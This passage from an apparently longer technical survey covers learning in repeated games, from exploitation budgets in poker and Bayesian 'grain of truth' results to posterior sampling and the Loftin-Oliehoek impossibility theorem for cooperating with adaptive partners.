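| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Full best response to the model in half of all hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Full best response, but only after test plays have proved profitable | 0.034 | not reported |

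Restricting the response reduced the highest exploitability by more than 90% compared with the half-and-half method, and lowered the gain only slightly. But the agent won less than a fifth of what was available, mainly because it was slow to confirm the opponents' flaws. It faced 12 opponents who deviated slightly in many situations, and acted against one of them in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000.

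Caution can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence it needs. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made serious mistakes in a rare situation, and a best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each. The agent won nothing extra in 800 hands. It played its equilibrium policy while it waited for evidence of the mistakes, and that policy seldom led to the situation where the opponents made them.

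The budget is also only as reliable as the best response used to check it. In Leduc, calculating the exact best response takes about 3 milliseconds. In a game too large for an exact calculation, the check would have to use a trained exploiter instead, and if the exploiter missed a weakness, a policy well over the budget could pass.

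## Matching pennies: when Bayesian learners reach a best response and when their beliefs stop them

In most of the poker experiments, only one player adapted. When both players adapt, each has to predict a co-player who is also making predictions. A co-player that learns still has a policy, so the other player can in principle work it out, but only if they considered that policy possible from the start.

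Economists have studied this problem with ideal learners that have unlimited computing power. Such a learner assigns a prior probability to each policy the co-player might have, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round, and always maximises its expected payoff. If this learner fails to find a best response, the cause can't be a short memory or a poor training method.

### A grain of truth

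Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such learners come close to equilibrium play in an infinitely repeated game. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action.
- Each player gives the other's true policy a positive probability from the start. This is the "grain of truth".
- Each player maximises its expected discounted payoff under its current beliefs.

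The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. For any small number $\varepsilon$, their play eventually resembles that of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. But Levy (2014) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play can stay far from that of every exact equilibrium.

The learner's predictions become accurate even if its prior contains only a small "grain of truth", meaning a small positive probability on the co-player's true policy. If that policy is deterministic and has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the co-player's actual moves can't fall below 1/1,000, because the true policy alone contributes that much. Each round in which the learner gave the actual move a probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most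 nine such rounds, however long the match lasts. A similar argument limits the total error when the co-player randomises.

This limit applies only to predictions about the path of play, the moves the players actually make. The learner can remain wrong forever about what the co-player would have done if the learner had acted differently.

### Beliefs that play never tests

The three-step partner from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, who cooperates only after three cooperations in a row, is an example. Suppose that $\gamma=0.8$ and that the learner assigns a probability of 40% to this partner and 60% to an unconditional defector. A test is worthwhile only if the probability of the three-step partner is at least 52%, so the learner defects. Both kinds of partner then defect too, so the probabilities never change. The learner predicts every move correctly but never finds out that cooperating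 would have earned more.

All of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions can hold in this example. The learner has a large grain of truth, and the partner is also playing optimally if it expects the learner to defect in every round. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion also holds, because the players make exactly the moves that two unconditional defectors would make, and those defectors' policies form an equilibrium. The theorem therefore applies to the moves the players make, but a player's policy may still be far from a best response to its partner's actual policy.

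Fudenberg and Levine call this kind of outcome a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens on the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. The learner and the three-step partner are in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, because the learner could gain by switching to cooperation.

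### Nachbar's objection and Norman's reply

A grain of truth is hard to arrange because each player must consider the other's policy possible, and that policy is itself a best response to the other player's beliefs. The set of policies the players consider must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

Some small sets of policies contain a best response for a player who is unsure which policy in the set its co-player follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of grim trigger policies with different starting dates. Each policy cooperates until its date or until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player unsure of its co-player's date responds best by choosing a date of its own, so its best response is also in the set. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat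 breaks this property, because the best responses then fall outside the set.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in a large class of games no beliefs can meet three requirements at once:

- **Learnability:** the players learn to predict each other's moves, whichever policies in the set they follow.
- **Consistency:** the set contains a policy for each player that is nearly optimal given its beliefs.
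- **Diversity:** the set includes simple variations of its policies, such as the same policy with the two actions swapped, so that it doesn't assume in advance that the players will coordinate.

Matching pennies belongs to this class. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A player who always makes the same choice may get 0, while one who correctly anticipates even the most hostile co-player gets at least 1/2. The objection applies whenever the amount a player can guarantee with a fixed choice is lower than the amount guaranteed by correct anticipation. In the prisoner's dilemma both amounts are 1, so the objection does not apply.

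Suppose, for example, that each player is certain that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each can learn that probability from past frequencies, but the best way to use it is to favour whichever side has done better so far. That policy depends on past play, so neither player considers it possible that the other is using it.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires too much. In a game where both players earn nothing if they choose the same side and something if they choose different sides, "always heads" is a bad policy against another player who always chooses heads. Nachbar calls such a player an "evil twin", and his proof uses the fact that one exists for every policy in the set. But the twin also earns nothing, and it would switch to tails if it were maximising its own payoff. Norman therefore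 requires only that players can learn to predict the moves that optimal play produces.

With this weaker requirement, learning and optimising are compatible in many coordination games. Suppose that two players earn 1 each for making the same choice and that each believes the other has fixed odds. If both choose heads in the first round, each expects heads again, so both choose heads forever. Their behaviour now fits their beliefs. (If they start with different choices, each may switch to the other's last choice and miss again, so success isn't certain.)

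Norman's reply does not work for matching pennies. A co-player who exploits a predictable policy in that game is acting in its own interest, so a rational player has to expect such a co-player.

Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) presents another difficulty. In simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium. For example, suppose we add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. A player then has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, which happens with probability zero. So both players choose deterministically, and if they could predict each other, the one who was losing would switch.

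### A set of policies that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of policies with a grain of truth. The main obstacle to finding such a set is circular prediction. If each player in matching pennies predicts the other by running the other's program, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program that can flip coins would print 1 with a probability above some number $p$. (It is unrelated to a best-response oracle.) The program may consult the same oracle, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$, which prevents contradictions. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to print, then prints the other. If the oracle gives each answer half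 the time, the program prints each digit half the time, so its probability of printing 1 is exactly $p = 1/2$ and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Now consider every policy that a program can carry out with the help of one such oracle. The programs form a list, so a prior can give each policy on it a positive probability. With the oracle's help, a program can also work out the expected payoffs $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ of two actions under that prior, on a scale from 0 to 1. To choose between them, it asks the oracle whether another program, which prints 1 with probability

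$$\tfrac12\big[V(a)-V(b)+1\big],$$

does so more than half the time. The answer is yes if $a$ is better and no if $b$ is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The best response is therefore also a policy that a program can carry out with the oracle, so it belongs to the set.

No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracles with answers that eventually settle on the right values. However, there is no general way to tell when the answers have settled.

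In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended this work to games with any finite number of actions and proved that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this set of policies. The 2016 paper had said the theorem guarantees that every player's policy becomes nearly a best response. The three-step partner shows that this is too strong. Wyeth and colleagues stated the theorem for the players' moves rather than their policies. They also corrected the earlier claim that players must know their co-players are Bayesian.

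In matching pennies with known rules, players who care almost only about the next round therefore end up choosing each side about half the time, even though maximising expected payoff never requires a player to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails are equally good.

Wyeth and colleagues explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's theorem also requires that, for every policy that randomises, the set contain a deterministic policy that only takes actions the first policy takes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's set violates this condition. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, which is more possibilities than the set can contain. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value.

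All players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Two players who fear disaster

The result for matching pennies depends on the players knowing the rules. A player who knows them can secure an average of 1/2 by flipping a coin, so it won't accept less, whatever it believes about the co-player. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also studied players who see only their own actions and rewards, and don't know what game they are in or even that there is another player.

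In their example, player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads.

| | Player 1 (wins if the coins match) | Player 2 (wins if they differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Heads, heads, tails, repeated | Always heads |
| Average reward | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Best response | Always heads | Tails, tails, heads, repeated |
| Average reward of the best response | 1 | 1 |

Neither player ever changes its policy, although both are Bayesian and maximise their expected payoff. The reason is a "dogmatic prior", which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, introduced. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary prior that gives every possible environment some probability, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the player will be stuck with. The construction adds a disaster environment $\nu$. It behaves just as $\xi$ predicts as long as the player follows $\pi$,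 but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the disaster environment a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 91% for $\varepsilon=0.1$. While the player follows $\pi$, the disaster environment and the ordinary prior predict the same rewards, so this probability doesn't change.

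Suppose $\gamma=0.8$, and measure payoffs so that winning every round has a value of 1. Once player 2 has learned the pattern of its rewards, it expects at least 0.26 from always choosing heads. If it switches to tails, it believes there is a 91% chance that its payoff will be 0. Even if it expected to win every later round under the ordinary part of its beliefs, switching would be worth only 0.09. Player 2 therefore keeps choosing heads. Player 1 has even less reason to switch, because following its pattern is always worth at least 0.59.

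Both players have a grain of truth, because the ordinary prior includes the real game and the real co-player. A single win after a deviation would prove the disaster imaginary, but neither player ever deviates. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein conclude that when Bayesian players don't know the game, no useful convergence result is possible without further assumptions about their priors.

Leike and Hutter devised dogmatic priors to study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which gives a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following almost any policy, provided the policy doesn't earn too little reward. This contradicts researchers' earlier conjecture, recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Dogmatic priors are artificial, but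 a milder version of the same problem kept the learner from testing the three-step partner, even though its prior was quite reasonable.

### Posterior sampling

A learner can escape from such beliefs by sometimes acting on a hypothesis that it considers unlikely. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, does this by repeating two steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis about the environment at random, according to the current probabilities.
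2. Follow the policy that would be optimal if the hypothesis were true, for long enough to see its effects, and then draw again.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use the discount factor to set the length of the second step, which has to cover almost all of the weight that the learner gives to future rewards. At $\gamma=0.8$, for example, 21 rounds cover 99% of it. The uncovered share shrinks towards zero as the match goes on, so the second step gets longer.

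Suppose again that the learner gives the three-step partner a probability of 40%. At each draw, it has a 40% chance of picking this hypothesis, and if it does, it cooperates for 21 rounds. The partner starts to cooperate in the fourth round, which rules out the unconditional defector, and from then on the learner always cooperates. This takes two or three draws on average, whereas the learner that maximised its expected payoff would never have found out which partner it had.

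If the partner always defects, a learner that tests the hypothesis by posterior sampling cooperates for all 21 rounds, even though the partner's defection in the fourth round already refutes the hypothesis. The learner loses 4.95 points, whereas it would lose 2.95 with a planned test that stops after four cooperations.

A dogmatic player also escapes, because at each draw it has a 9% chance of setting aside the disaster hypothesis and picking one from its ordinary prior. If the hypothesis it picks favours a different move, the player tries that move, and in matching pennies a single win refutes the disaster hypothesis.

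Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved that this works whenever the learner's list of hypotheses is countable and includes the truth. The expected difference between the best possible payoff and the learner's payoff shrinks to zero. To see why, let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\rho$ the hypothesis that the learner has drawn, with optimal policies $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$. If $V_\rho^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\rho$, then late in the match

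$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu}\approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu}\le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho}$$

The first approximation holds because the learner also draws the true hypothesis from time to time and then follows $\pi_\mu$. If $\rho$ were wrong about the results, it would lose its probability. The inequality holds because $\pi_\rho$ is optimal under $\rho$. The last approximation holds because the learner follows $\pi_\rho$, which tests $\rho$'s predictions for that policy. The policy the learner follows is therefore almost as good as the best one.

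The proof gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to predict how well a learner will do in a match of a given length. It also allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rarer. A learner can satisfy the guarantee even if it falls into a trap, a situation it can't recover from, because all its actions there are equally bad and therefore count as optimal.

Exploration can also lose more than it gains. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. At $\gamma=0.8$, a player who maximises its expected payoff uses the first machine and loses 1 point over 100 rounds compared with the best machine. A posterior sampler always draws a hypothesis in which one of the other machines is best, so it tries about 50 of them on average and loses about 50 points.

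### The convergence theorem

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein combined posterior sampling with reflective oracles, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proofs. Suppose that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out the game and every player's policy, and that each policy eventually becomes optimal on average in every environment of this kind, as posterior sampling does. Then for every player and every $\varepsilon>0$,

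$$\Pr\big[\text{best-response gap at time }t<\varepsilon\big]\to 1\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

The players don't need to know the rules, and the game doesn't have to be a repeated one. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior probabilities must sum to exactly 1. Many priors that favour simple hypotheses sum to less than 1, so a sampler that used one might fail to draw any hypothesis.

This theorem is stronger than Kalai and Lehrer's in that it limits the best-response gap itself. It therefore rules out a pair that stays stuck like the learner and the three-step partner. But it only covers situations the players reach. They may still respond badly to histories that never occur, because they can't learn about parts of the game they don't visit.

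### Equilibrium without cooperation

Two players can converge to equilibrium and still never cooperate, since constant mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which equilibrium they reach can depend on their initial beliefs. Take the grim trigger policies with different dates, at $\gamma=0.8$. Suppose that each player gives a probability of $p$ to a co-player who never defects first, and almost all the rest to one who starts defecting in the second round. Defecting at once then earns 9. Cooperating until the other player defects earns 15 in the first case and 6.2 in the second, so it is better when

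$$15p+6.2(1-p)>9$$

or when $p$ is above about 32%. Two players with $p=40\%$ cooperate forever, while two players with $p=20\%$ both defect in the first round and never stop.

Posterior sampling makes cooperation less likely here. With $p=40\%$, each player has a 60% chance of drawing the hypothesis that the other will defect in the second round, and the best response to that is to defect in the first. Both players cooperate in the first round only if neither draws this hypothesis, which happens in 16% of matches. In the other 84%, both defect from the second round on. Defecting is then a best response for both, so the outcome satisfies the convergence theorem. But two players who maximised expected payoff under the same beliefs would have cooperated forever.

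## A coordination game with an unforgiving or slow partner: why no learner always succeeds

The Bayesian learners in matching pennies started with a list of possible co-players that included the real one. Suppose instead that a learner knows the game's payoffs but has no such list, and that its partner may follow any policy. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that every learner will end up earning less with some partner than the best simple policy would have earned with that partner, even if the partner forgives all mistakes.

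### Two unforgiving partners

In their opening example, the agent has two actions and its partner has three. The table shows the agent's payoff.

| | Partner plays $b_1$ | Partner plays $b_2$ | Partner plays $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays $a_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays $a_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent faces one of two grim trigger partners. The first plays $b_1$ until the agent plays $a_2$, then plays $b_3$ forever. The second plays $b_2$ until the agent plays $a_1$, then also plays $b_3$ forever. An agent that always plays $a_1$ against the first partner, or $a_2$ against the second, earns 2 per round.

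No agent can earn 2 with both partners, because its first action already triggers one of them. The partner's first move reveals which partner it is, but by then the agent has made its own first move. If the agent opens with $a_1$ with probability $p$, its long-run average is at most $1+p$ with the partner that wants $a_1$ and $2-p$ with the other. These bounds add up to 3, so the lower of the two averages can't exceed 3/2. The agent can reach 3/2 with both partners by choosing its first action with equal odds and repeating it forever.

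Both partners follow fixed reactive policies, so neither learns. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between partners who want to cooperate, but they think a partner could reasonably switch permanently to a safe policy if the agent doesn't behave as expected at the start.

### What the partner would have done

Researchers often judge a learner by its external regret. This is how much more per round the best single action would have earned if the partner's actions had stayed the same:

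$$\max_{e}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[G(e,b_t)-G(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the agent and its partner in round $t$, and $G$ is the agent's payoff. Loftin and Oliehoek instead use adaptive regret, which takes account of how the partner would have reacted:

$$\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the partner's policy, $\pi$ the agent's, $V$ the long-run average payoff per round, and $E$ a list of alternative policies, or experts. Adaptive regret resembles the best-response gap, but it compares the agent only with the policies on the list. It also uses average payoffs instead of discounted ones, so a finite number of bad rounds doesn't count.

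The two measures can favour opposite policies. An example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect" and the partner plays tit-for-tat.

| Agent's policy | Average payoff | External regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A learner that minimises external regret will therefore defect. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that with some co-players that have short memories, any sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret (a close relative of adaptive regret), and vice versa.

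### When a bounded trial is enough

The strategic experts algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, designed for partners that react, follows each expert for several rounds and records what it actually earns. It divides the match into phases:

1. In phase $i$, it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$. Otherwise it picks the expert with the best average so far.
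2. If this is the $n$th time it has picked that expert, it follows the expert for $n$ rounds.
3. It updates the expert's average, giving every round equal weight.

The random picks never stop but become rare, with about 7 expected in the first 1,000 phases and 14 in the first million.

Against tit-for-tat, a phase of $n$ rounds of defection earns at most $1+4/n$ per round, and a phase of $n$ rounds of cooperation earns at least $3-3/n$. When phases last at least four rounds, cooperation therefore earns more per round, whatever happened before.

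De Farias and Megiddo prove that the algorithm succeeds if the partner is "flexible". This means that there are constants $c$ and $r>1/4$, and a long-run average $\mu_e$ for each expert $e$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\text{average payoff from following } e \text{ for } s \text{ rounds}-\mu_e\Big|\ \le\ \frac{c}{s^{r}}$$

whatever happened before the trial. The same length of trial then gives a reliable estimate at any point in the match. With a flexible partner, the algorithm's average payoff eventually reaches at least the highest $\mu_e$ with probability one, so it has no adaptive regret.

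Tit-for-tat and the partner that waits for three cooperations are both flexible for the two experts above. Grim trigger isn't, because an agent that always cooperates from now on will earn 3 per round if it has never defected and 0 if it has.

If the partner is not flexible, de Farias and Megiddo guarantee only that the algorithm does as well as each expert did in the rounds when the algorithm followed it. This guarantee may be weak, because an algorithm can meet it after losing the chance to earn more. In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, both actions earn 1 forever after a wrong first move, so the guarantee holds even though 2 was available at the start.

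De Farias and Megiddo give another example of this, using matching pennies. The co-player chooses at random for the first $s$ rounds. After that, it always plays tails if the learner's first $s$ choices matched a secret string, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. The learner gets no hints about the string and only one attempt, so for $s=10$ its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 1,024.

The follow-or-explore method, which learned to cooperate with the three-step partner, slightly weakens the flexibility requirement. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, the necessary trial may grow longer during the match, provided it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, which is about 32 after a million rounds.

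*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) also extended the approach to infinitely many experts. Its bound on the speed of convergence uses a schedule in which trial number $t$ lasts $t^{1/16}$ rounds, rounded down, so every trial before number 65,536 lasts one round.

Learning can be faster with a partner that reacts only to the agent's last few actions. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) reports that the agent can then keep its total regret relative to policies without memory to order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, and that no method does better in general. Over a million rounds, this is an average regret of about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants.

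### Why fictitious play needs longer and longer trials

These guarantees don't cover some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, a player assumes its co-player will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and plays a best response to those frequencies.

Suppose that both players earn 2 points if both choose A, 1 point if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The agent has played B for 1,000 rounds, and its partner uses fictitious play. The partner will choose A only if A makes up more than a third of the agent's past actions, so the agent must play A for 500 rounds, earning nothing, before its partner follows. After another 500 rounds at 2 points each, the agent has averaged 1 point per round since switching, the same as if it had kept playing B. If it had played B for a million rounds before switching, it would need a million rounds of A to catch up.

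The necessary trial thus grows in proportion to the length of the match, much faster than follow or explore allows. Loftin and Oliehoek use a similar example to prove that fictitious play isn't always flexible. Fictitious play is still forgiving, because an agent that commits to A will eventually earn 2 per round whatever it did before.

Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner "open-ended" if it has this property for every expert:

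$$V(e,\phi\mid h)=\mu_e\quad\text{for every history } h$$

With an open-ended partner, an agent that commits to expert $e$ for good gets the same long-run average whenever it starts, but there is no limit on how long it may have to wait to approach that average. Every flexible partner is open-ended. In every game where the players share the same payoffs, fictitious play is open-ended for experts that always play one action. The grim trigger partners are not open-ended, because the agent can't undo some mistakes.

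### The impossibility theorem

The theorem uses a game in which each player has $N$ actions, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each expert always plays one of these actions. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any $N\ge3$, any learner and any small $\delta>0$, there is an open-ended partner with which

$$\text{adaptive regret}\ \ge\ \frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

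For small $\delta$, this is about 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten and close to 0.5 with very many. The partner in the proof depends on the learner, so a different learner may do well with the same partner. The proof has separate cases for learners that eventually stop exploring and learners that never do.

### Learners that stop exploring

Suppose a learner always settles on one action eventually. We first pair it with a partner that chooses at random in every round. By some round $\tau$, the learner has almost certainly settled, and there is some action X that it settles on with probability at most $1/N$.

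The real partner also plays at random for $\tau$ rounds. After that, it plays X whenever the learner's previous action was X, and otherwise continues at random. Always playing X would earn an average of 1. But until round $\tau$ this partner behaves like the random one, so the learner has at most a $1/N$ chance of having settled on X. If it has settled on another action, it matches its partner only by chance, in $1/N$ of the rounds. Its expected average is therefore at most $2/N+\delta$, which is little more than 0.2 with ten actions.

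This partner is a fixed reactive policy that uses only a round counter and the learner's last action. It is also flexible, because $\tau$ stays the same throughout the match, so the strategic experts algorithm would learn to cooperate with it. The learner fails because it stops exploring too early.

### Learners that never stop exploring

If the learner never settles on one action, the partner can always wait longer to match than the learner will keep playing the same action. Each time the learner switches to a new action, the partner calculates how long the learner is likely to keep playing it, plays at random for that long, and only then starts to match. If the learner tries actions for 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds, the partner would start matching in rounds 2, 3, 5 and 9 of those trials, but the learner has already switched by then.

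A learner that randomises can sometimes stay with an action longer than predicted. To keep this unlikely, the partner halves the allowed chance of error after every switch, so that these chances add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then sees only random play and averages $1/N$. Yet if it had committed to any action at any point, its partner would have joined it after a finite wait, and its long-run average would have been 1.

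The strategic experts algorithm and follow or explore both keep exploring forever, so both can fail in this way. Poland and Hutter had already described a similar trap, in which a player who curses once goes to hell and can leave at time $t$ only by praying for $t$ rounds in a row. A player using follow or explore keeps interrupting these prayers to explore, and with probability one eventually stays in hell.

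A learner might also decide at random whether to settle. Let $q$ be the probability that it never settles when its partner plays at random. Ignoring $\delta$, its regret is at least $(N-2)/N-q$ with the partner that rewards only X, and at least $q(N-1)/N$ with the partner whose wait lengthens. With ten actions, these bounds are $0.8-q$ and $0.9q$. The larger bound is smallest at $q\approx0.42$, where both are about 0.38. The theorem's figure of 0.32 is lower because its formula is simplified.

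### Which partners learn

| Partner | Learns? | Flexible? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | No | No | No |
| Fictitious play | Yes | Not always | Yes, if payoffs are shared |
| Random for $\tau$ rounds, then rewards X | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lengthening wait | No | No | Yes |

The impossibility theorem holds even if the partner doesn't learn. The partner with the lengthening wait has the learner's algorithm built into its policy, so it has nothing to learn, though it needs an unlimited memory of the match. Learning partners are the reason for studying open-ended policies, but the theorem doesn't show that any of them defeats every learner. For example, in a game with shared payoffs, an agent that knew its partner used fictitious play could commit to the action with the highest possible payoff.

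### What the theorem leaves open

Adaptive regret can seem unfair because it penalizes the agent for early mistakes that it couldn't have avoided. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore also define open-ended regret, which compares the agent with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible start. In the grim trigger example, the expert could still earn 1 per round, so an agent that makes the wrong first move has no open-ended regret. The theorem's bound also applies to open-ended regret, because with an open-ended partner an expert earns the same average after any start, so the two measures agree.

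The theorem's use of long-run averages matters more. If a partner demands a wait of more than 50 rounds, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 loses almost nothing by refusing to wait. So the theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for posterior sampling, which concerns discounted payoffs and a learner whose list of hypotheses includes the truth.

The partner in the proof may also be impossible to program. To choose how long to wait, it can simulate the learner until a switch becomes almost certain, but if the learner might never switch, the simulation may run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner can have no adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner.

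### Assuming that the partner is rational

In the matching game, a partner that shares the agent's payoffs would also lose by making the agent wait. The theorem allows this behaviour because it places no conditions on what the partner wants. Loftin and Oliehoek propose two ways to rule out pointless reactions.

One approach is to assume that the partner plays a best response to its beliefs about the agent and uses the simplest program that does so. If the partner is certain that the agent always plays $a_1$, it will always play $b_1$, because a grim trigger needs a larger program and earns no more. If the partner considers $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally likely, it will adapt to what the agent does, because the higher payoff justifies the larger program.

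The other is to limit how many steps of reasoning the partner's policy involves. Level-0 players ignore the past, level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and players at higher levels adapt to players who are themselves adapting. This limit would replace a limit on memory. Loftin and Oliehoek left it to future work to find learners that succeed under either assumption.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes a different definition. It calls a group of agents socially intelligent if each member has low external regret with any partner, and any two members do about as well together as they would in some equilibrium, where no other equilibrium is better for both. Such groups exist, because their members can follow a shared convention and switch permanently to an ordinary low-regret learning algorithm if their regret grows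 too large.

But no single agent can count on cooperating with every such group. Members of a group might begin with a secret sequence of moves and stop trying to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. They would still meet the definition, because low external regret doesn't require them to cooperate with outsiders.

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) therefore let the agent study records of the group's members playing each other. If the members cooperate among themselves but may punish outsiders without limit, the agent must learn to imitate their opening exactly. When each player has two actions and the opening lasts ten rounds, more than a million histories are possible.

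If the members also have low external regret, the agent can imitate them just long enough to learn what its partner wants, then commit to a suitable mixture of actions. This result depends on the partner learning to respond well to that mixture. It also needs far fewer records than imitating for the whole match, because the bound on the imitation error contains a factor of $N^{2(k+1)}$ for $k$ imitated rounds. With two actions, that factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about $6\times10^{60}$ for a whole match of 100.

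### Limiting the partner's memory or its possible rules

Other researchers still require low regret but restrict how the co-player can react. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied opponents that respond to the learner's policies from recent episodes. Limited memory and a fixed response rule aren't enough, because the learner may still have to try nearly every policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, there are about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, the learner can keep total regret to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes.

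*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the learner can't see the full state of the game or the opponent's private observations. The result assumes that any error in the learner's model of the game shows up within a few observations. It also extends to opponents whose memory has no fixed limit but fades quickly.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) also requires the opponent's memory to fade. It proves that low regret is impossible in general against an opponent with perfect memory. One of its efficient methods, which limits a simplified form of regret, requires memory to fade so fast that the opponent in a two-player game hardly reacts at all. If the opponent cooperates with 80% probability after one history, it must cooperate with at least 70% probability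 after every other. Tit-for-tat is far from meeting this requirement because its probability of cooperating moves between 0% and 100%.

Assuming that the partner learns in a particular way can also help. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) shows that an existing algorithm has vanishing policy regret if its opponent follows a certain low-regret rule. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers an opponent that uses one of several known learning rules, each based on counts of recent actions. If the rules don't randomise, the agent can identify the right one by playing sequences of actions that the rules respond to differently. With 10 possible rules and a memory of 20 rounds, this takes on the order of 200 rounds, after which the agent can calculate its best sequence of actions. For rules that randomise, the paper guarantees about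 half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible per round in a long match.

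## Sequence models in repeated games: adapting to a co-player without retraining

No learner succeeds with every possible partner, but an agent can prepare for the kinds of partner it is likely to meet. Sequence models suit this approach. These networks, of which language models are the best known, read a history step by step and predict or choose what comes next. Their input includes the match so far, so their behaviour can change during a match while their weights stay the same, which is called in-context adaptation.

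Two studies examine what happens when agents of this kind play each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that learned to cooperate. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proved that a certain kind of agent comes close to equilibrium, and ran tests with a language model.

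### Training in a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. A lone defector earns 2 and the other player −1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2.

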